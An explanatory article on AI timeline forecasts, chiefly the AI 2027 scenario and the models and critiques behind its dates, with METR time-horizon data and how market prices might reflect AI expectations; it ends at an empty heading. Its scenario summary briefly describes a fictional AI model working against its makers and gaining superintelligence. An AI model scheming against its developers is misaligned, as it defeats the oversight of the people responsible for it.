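# Whether AI progress is outrunning forecasts such as AI 2027, and how markets price AI timelines

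## What the forecasts are about and what a market price can reveal

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. Most forecasters have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though different groups draw the line in different places. Economists more often write about transformative AI, which they define by its consequences, as AI that greatly and lastingly changes living standards or threatens human survival. Evidence about how near either one is comes from forecasters, who publish dates and argue for them, and from market prices. Investors mostly keep their views private, but they trade bonds and shares whose value depends on the economy of the next ten or thirty years, so prices should partly reflect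 what they expect.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast, is written as a story. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and had correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports.

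The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are clumsy and find few users outside coding and research. By early 2026 OpenBrain uses its own models for AI research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. Late that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Running 200,000 copies quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. By September a successor that is better than any human at AI research has raised the speed-up to about fiftyfold. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that this model is working against its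 makers, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has artificial superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

### The most likely year and the median year

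The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the forecasters' mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027, which is how people may read the title. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

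The two numbers come apart because forecasts of this kind are lopsided. An invention can't arrive before today, but it can arrive very late or never, so the probabilities bunch up in the next few years and then trail off. Suppose a forecaster writing in 2025 gives these chances (the figures are invented):

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
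| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. Although 2027 is this forecaster's most likely year, they would still give odds of three to one against arrival by the end of 2027.

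In Kokotajlo's case, the mismatch arose because his forecast changed after the team started writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the work began, which was 2027. That median moved to 2028 in February 2025, but the team left the story unchanged. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario, Alexander admitted that changing it would have been annoying and suggested treating it as roughly an 80th percentile scenario for speed.

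The distinction matters when judging whether forecasters have changed their minds. Several newspapers compared the old mode of 2027 with newer medians, which overstated how much later the forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but counting from 2027 makes the shift look a year longer than it was. The dates have since moved earlier again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance at 35–65% that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

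### How fast, by when, and with what effect on the economy

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, half a year before that November revision. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

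That 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the panel's two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so its unconditional median is later. Part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes from definitions, since *AI 2027* dates the superhuman coder from when OpenBrain has it internally, before customers can buy it. But in the scenario the public gets a cheaper version within months, so a difference of two decades must come mostly from real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

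People who argue about timelines are also often answering different questions: how fast AI ability grows, when it will cross a certain line, or when ordinary working life will change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi similarly separates the time until a system with given abilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world.

The date of a milestone depends on how much ability it requires as well as how fast ability grows. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how many hours a human expert would need. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, doubling every four months. If automating all of a company's programming requires a horizon of one working month, about 160 hours, the AI will reach it in 13 months. If it requires a working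 year, about 2,000 hours, the AI will take 28 months. Two people who agree on every measurement so far can therefore have forecasts more than a year apart. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

The date of a milestone also doesn't determine when the economy changes. Even in *AI 2027*, superintelligence exists in December 2027 but reaches the general public and starts to transform the economy only by mid-2028 (AI Futures Project), and Alexander's summary has most of the economy automated by about 2029. Some specialists expect faster AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt it. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters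 what would follow if AI research sped up.

The doubters' best-known case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades". A review in the online law journal Jotwell explains their reasoning with a legal example: building a new language model is invention, making it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Most of what AI has achieved so far falls under invention.

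Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, calls this camp "the patient". Its members expect AI to displace and complement workers over several decades, because AI makes unpredictable mistakes and companies are slow to reorganise. "The alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within roughly ten years. The patient tend to doubt both the technology and the speed of adoption, but it is possible to doubt only the speed of adoption. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes, for example, expect models to be extremely capable at many tasks by 2030 but don't expect whole occupations to vanish by then. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if all progress stopped, the AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets.

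So AI can improve rapidly while office work is automated slowly, at least for a while. It's hard to know whether adoption will keep depending on people. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligent system advises officials, designs factories and manages the transition itself, which removes many of the delays that people who expect slow adoption are counting on. Those delays will remain if AI never becomes that capable or if people don't let it do this work.

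### What counts as acceleration

In everyday speech "accelerating" often means no more than "growing fast". Here it has an exact meaning. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d), or equivalently log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second form describes a straight line with slope 1/*d*, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a doubling instead of a fixed number of hours. Acceleration means that the doubling time *d* gets shorter, which makes the line steeper.

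A horizon that doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, gains more hours with each step but isn't accelerating in this sense. If the four doublings took six, five, four and three months, the horizon would reach 16 hours after 18 months instead of 24, and the line would bend upwards throughout. Forecasters call such growth superexponential. Growth can also speed up once and then hold steady at the faster rate. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onwards. This would be such a case if the doubling time stayed at four months.

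Some scales are already logarithmic. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points. Steady progress then appears on an ordinary axis as the same number of points gained each year, and acceleration as an increase in the number gained per year.

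*AI 2027* bases its dates up to the end of 2026 largely on extending existing trends in a straight line. For 2027 it assumes faster progress than those trends imply, because it expects AI to be doing much of the work of improving AI by then. Progress could therefore speed up noticeably and still fall behind the scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a separate worry that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in messy real work. If so, even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores may not track that ability.

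### Bonds, shares and what their prices contain

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, often a government, promises specific payments on set dates. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by buying at today's price and holding the bond until the last payment. When the price falls, the yield rises. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs about $67.60 at a yield of 4% and about $61.40 at 5%. Traders measure small changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

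The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation, or how much purchasing power a lender expects to gain. If the yield is 4.5% and expected inflation is 2.5%, the real rate is 2%. The US Treasury also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields show the real rate directly. Economists who connect real rates to AI start with why people save. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon.

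The price of a share in a company depends on the profits investors expect the company to earn, with later and riskier profits counting for less. Advanced AI could raise the price by multiplying the company's profits, or lower it by shifting business to a competitor. Higher interest rates would also lower the price, because they reduce what distant profits are worth today. AI 2027 depicts a scenario in which the boost to profits outweighs the other effects and the stock market rises 30% in 2026.

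A market price reflects a probability-weighted average of possible outcomes, which can be far from the outcome anyone thinks most likely. If investors think a company has a 5% chance of winning the race to AGI, and its shares will be worth $1,000 if it wins and $100 otherwise, the average is $145 a share. Nobody expects the shares to end up at $145, and that price doesn't mean investors expect AGI. The average also gives more weight to investors with more money, so one large fund can outweigh thousands of small savers.

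Attitudes to risk can also push a market price away from the probability that investors assign to an event. Suppose a contract pays $100 next year if some event happens, and investors agree that the chance is 20%. If they cared only about average winnings, the contract would cost $20, ignoring interest. But if the event would make everyone so rich that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much to them as it would otherwise, the fair price is $100 × (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about $11. If the event were a calamity that made an extra dollar worth twice as much, the same calculation would give about $33. An observer who read these prices as probabilities would infer 11% or 33%, although investors put the chance at 20% in both cases.

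The case for looking at prices rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the information available to investors. If public evidence showed that a bond was overpriced, investors would sell it until it no longer was. The hypothesis usually covers only public information, so it doesn't imply that prices reflect what AI companies know about their unreleased models. It is also hard to test, because when a price looks wrong, investors may have missed something or the economist may have misjudged investors' attitudes to risk, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

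Prices also reflect expectations about the economy much more directly than expectations about AI ability. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks offices will take until 2050 to adopt it has little reason to value a ten-year bond differently from someone who expects no AGI.

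## How the AI 2027 scenario arrives at its dates

The AI Futures Project published two calculations alongside the *AI 2027* story. The timelines forecast estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The team had already set the story in 2027 before it did most of this work. In 2024 Kokotajlo believed that AI was good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more tenfold increases in training on such tasks might fix that. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but that otherwise the two documents mainly explain the team's reasoning. They still show which assumptions lead to 2027 and how far the date moves when one of them changes.

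*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets a demanding standard for a superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown delays AI development.

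### Extending the trend in time horizons

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extrapolates from METR's measurements of time horizons. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. To estimate the doubling time, they weighed METR's long-run figure of seven months against a recent figure of three and a half, which came from only a few models. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2.5 and nine.

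Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the horizon must be. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks resembled real work. He raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks because they leave out difficulties of real projects, such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

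The last choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace, a 45% chance that the doublings would get faster, and a 10% chance that they would get slower. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

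The total never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* becomes. With *d* at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The table gives the dates these figures imply, counting from the same month and ignoring any help that AI gives to AI research.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (about 250 hours) | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
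| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

The disagreement over the required horizon changes the wait by more than two years if the doublings keep a steady pace, but by only eight months if they get faster. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years would add 31 months in the steady case and four in the faster one. Doubling the first doubling time to nine months would double all of these waits.

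Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have new models before they release them. They also assumed that AI would speed up research on its own successors. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make research on algorithms 8.5 times as fast, with smaller gains before that point. Since they attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, this would make overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

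This assumption had a large effect. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which later replaced these calculations, Lifland's median parameters gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 with faster doublings and in September 2028 with steady ones. Without AI speeding up research, the same parameters would give mid-2028 and mid-2031, respectively, so the speedup roughly halved the wait in both cases.

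Lifland and Jurkovic each ran the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain input from its range, to get a range of dates. Both forecasters' median date was 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. The best AI scored about 0.6 in early 2025, slightly below the median person's 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would reach 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve, in 2026.

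An AI with that score still couldn't replace a company's programmers. RE-Bench tasks are short, involve little existing code and come with a program that scores each attempt. The forecasters therefore listed the gaps between the benchmark and the job, and estimated how many months each would take to close at 2024's pace of progress. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own forecast with the same method, and two of them estimated the individual gaps.

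| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
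| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected the first gap to close sooner than the other two forecasters did, but gave much longer estimates for most of the other gaps. It noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An agent that improves its work by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that score well will struggle on tasks that have no score. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI able to manage month-long projects would already have learned most of what it needed to work from vague instructions.

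After allowing for AI's help with research, the method gave median dates for the superhuman coder of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All of them then moved their dates later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033, to account for factors outside the model. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch explained that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or give superhuman coding less than full priority. FutureSearch used the same framework, but its final median was about six years later than the date in the story, though its 80% range began in 2027.

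The accuracy of a list of gaps depends on how well the forecaster understands what the job involves. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that this approach has a poor record in AI, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Someone replied there that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepted the warning, since people once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover such surprises. Lifland allowed five and a half months for them, and FutureSearch allowed more than a year.

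### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast that focused on the time-horizon method. Much of it concerned the curve with faster doublings. Because that curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts, an AI limited to nanosecond-long tasks in March 2025 would become infinitely capable on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. titotal also objected that the forecasters chose the 10% reduction without explaining it and kept it fixed in every simulation, although few numbers in the model matter more.

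Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting doublings to get faster. Horizons had recently grown faster, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In reply, titotal argued that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for their curve, because many other curves fit it too. On skills, titotal said that language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects. Their forecasting model also fitted the past badly when titotal ran it backwards.

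In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project disagreed with most of this but admitted several errors. The bad fit to the past came largely from a bug in how the program calculated the research speed-up between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start of that period and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the program used a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median nine months later.

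Another critic, Peter Johnson, helped find further problems, the biggest of which concerned diminishing returns. The original model assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of improvement. But faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. According to Lifland's May 2025 update to *Timelines Forecast*, taking better account of this added 13 months to the median. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

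The team conceded that its original argument about the shape of the curve was underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given faster doublings more weight. If an AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland had also answered the point about nanoseconds by arguing that faster doublings are less likely to have begun when the horizon is shorter, and the May update includes this assumption.

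The argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but not to expect the bend before 2030 or each doubling to take 10% less time. On this point titotal's criticism still stands. Lifland told AXRP that the original 10% was crude. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend and on how to extend it.

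titotal also thought that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The team replied that anyone choosing a long and expensive education already relies on some guess about AI, even if they never put a number on it, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates what happens next. It also assumes that the company gets no additional computing power for training, so all further progress comes from better software.

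Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation includes two milestones on the way to superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, but faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the company's median one. For each milestone, they estimated an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. They also estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help.

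| Milestone | Median date | Date in the story | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

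To see how a multiplier shortens a stage, take the four years of human research between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5, the work would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. But the AI improves along the way, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. If it grows exponentially as the work proceeds, a stage that would take people *Y* years takes

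(Y ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁) years,

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and the end. This gives 0.4 years, or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives about four, because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The same formula turns the next 19 years of human work into three and a half months and the last 95 years into two.

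The multipliers came partly from surveys and partly from guesswork. A superhuman coder might speed up coding a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated what a company could gain by wasting less computing power, running smaller experiments and concentrating on its best project, and arrived at a multiplier of 5 for the coder. The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. Two calculations from surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. One survey asked only eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher. Another asked only five people from AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times normal speed.

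The 19 years depend on a rule for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of total research improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce one equal to its best. Total research therefore grows by half, from ten years to 15. The gap from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice the gap from median to best, so the total must grow by half twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, which is about 19 years of extra work. The five-year figure is an uncertain guess, and if it were ten, the same rule would give 60 extra years instead of 19.

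The resulting 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the superintelligent researcher to arrive about a year after the superhuman one, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a gap of about four months.

Some critics doubt that there would be an intelligence explosion. One objection is that if a task AI can't speed up takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI could also choose better experiments, getting more progress from the same amount of slow work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a harder objection, that research needs computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. The dispute is over *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows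 down if it is below 1. Erdil and Barnett thought *r* was probably near or below 1, the researcher Tom Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2, and the takeoff forecast implied about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their higher figure by arguing that Davidson mainly measured how little computing power new methods need to reproduce old abilities, which misses the value of abilities that old methods could never have reached.

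### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. The forecast dates move later if investment in chips slows, because effective compute then grows more slowly, and earlier if AI begins to speed up research.

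The first stage, in which AI automates coding, ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a company's human programmers. This is an easier standard than the superhuman coder, since the AI doesn't have to match 30 copies of every programmer working at 30 times normal speed. The model extends METR's time horizons as effective compute grows, until they reach the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Lifland this time gave a 90% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, but with a wide range for how much faster. If each doubling needs 99% as much progress as the one before, the result is hardly different from a steady exponential.

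In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, now defined as a system whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves. Automating coding alone has a limited effect on progress, because a company that can write any program instantly still has limited computing power for experiments. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that in the model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up software research only about 15-fold.

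The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if there is one. Research effort in the model is the number of experiments weighted by how well the company chooses them. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the AI's better taste multiplies research effort by 10^M. But ideas get harder to find, so making software ten times as efficient again requires total past research to grow by a factor of 10^β. With taste as the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up takes

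2^(β/M − 1)

times as long as the one before. If M is larger than β, this is less than 1 and progress gets faster and faster. With Lifland's median values, M is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each had taken about 30% less time. The newer model still has the doublings getting faster in 38% of simulations, and growth in computing power can keep progress going in the others.

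With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon method with faster doublings. Two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before that milestone, because of diminishing returns and the corrected speed-ups. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, the need for computing power in experiments added another, and new estimates for other parameters added the rest. Most of the change therefore came from how the team modelled research, and little from new measurements of AI.

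The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's parameters, a steady exponential put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than the curve with faster doublings. When Kokotajlo kept the steady exponential but used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved up to 2030. Changing either assumption can shift the forecast by four or five years, and METR's data didn't settle which assumptions to use.

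### Uplift and revenue in the August 2026 version

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive without using time horizons. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of about May 2028.

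The choice of endpoint matters much less here than it did with time horizons. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters more. If it was really 1.2 in August 2026, the wait would be 33 months instead of 21. With a starting uplift of 2 but a doubling time of three and a half months, the wait would be 15 months. Estimates of the starting uplift and the doubling time both depend heavily on what employees of AI companies report about their own productivity, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

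The revenue method relies on a past pattern in which the leading AI developer's annual revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reaches the Automated Coder milestone, and the model converts that guess into a level of ability on the index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the method accounts for neither.

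All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on the uplift parameters.

The August version also makes the intelligence explosion somewhat slower, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The team said its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies choose to slow it, AI could arrive later than forecast even if every number in the model is right.

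## Whether public measures of AI ability show acceleration

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates depend heavily on how quickly time horizons double and whether the doublings are getting faster. Two public measures, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown faster since about 2024 than before. It is harder to tell whether they sped up again in 2026, because the newest models can already do most of METR's older tasks.

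### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks it uses to test AI. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have no usable times, often because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

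An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person t hours. More capable agents have a higher α, and β sets how steeply the chance falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. With invented values of 2.4 for α and 0.6 for β, the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is just over three hours.

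Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven-month doublings to four

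METR published its original study in March 2025. The models it tested almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed only about 10% of tasks that take more than four hours, according to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*. METR projected that AI could automate a month's worth of a person's software work by 2032 if the length of tasks it can complete kept doubling every seven months, as it had for the previous six years.

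Time Horizon 1.1 reported faster recent progress than METR's earlier estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at seven months.

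Part of this change came from remeasuring existing models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early scores and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper, even without any new models. But on the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, well below the seven-month average, so the change of tasks can't account for the whole speed-up.

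A 16-hour horizon must double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 13.5 months if every four months, and ten months if every 89 days.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried, and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short. Such an error moves the whole trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks,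 but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they compared estimates of how hard each task is for AI with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI time horizons rose through most of this easier range between GPT-4, at four minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024.

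That could make progress in 2024 look faster than it was, but it can't explain the progress that followed. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The horizon had grown from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, which is 4.2 doublings, or one every three and a half months. All of these doublings were beyond the easy stretch.

### Running out of long tasks

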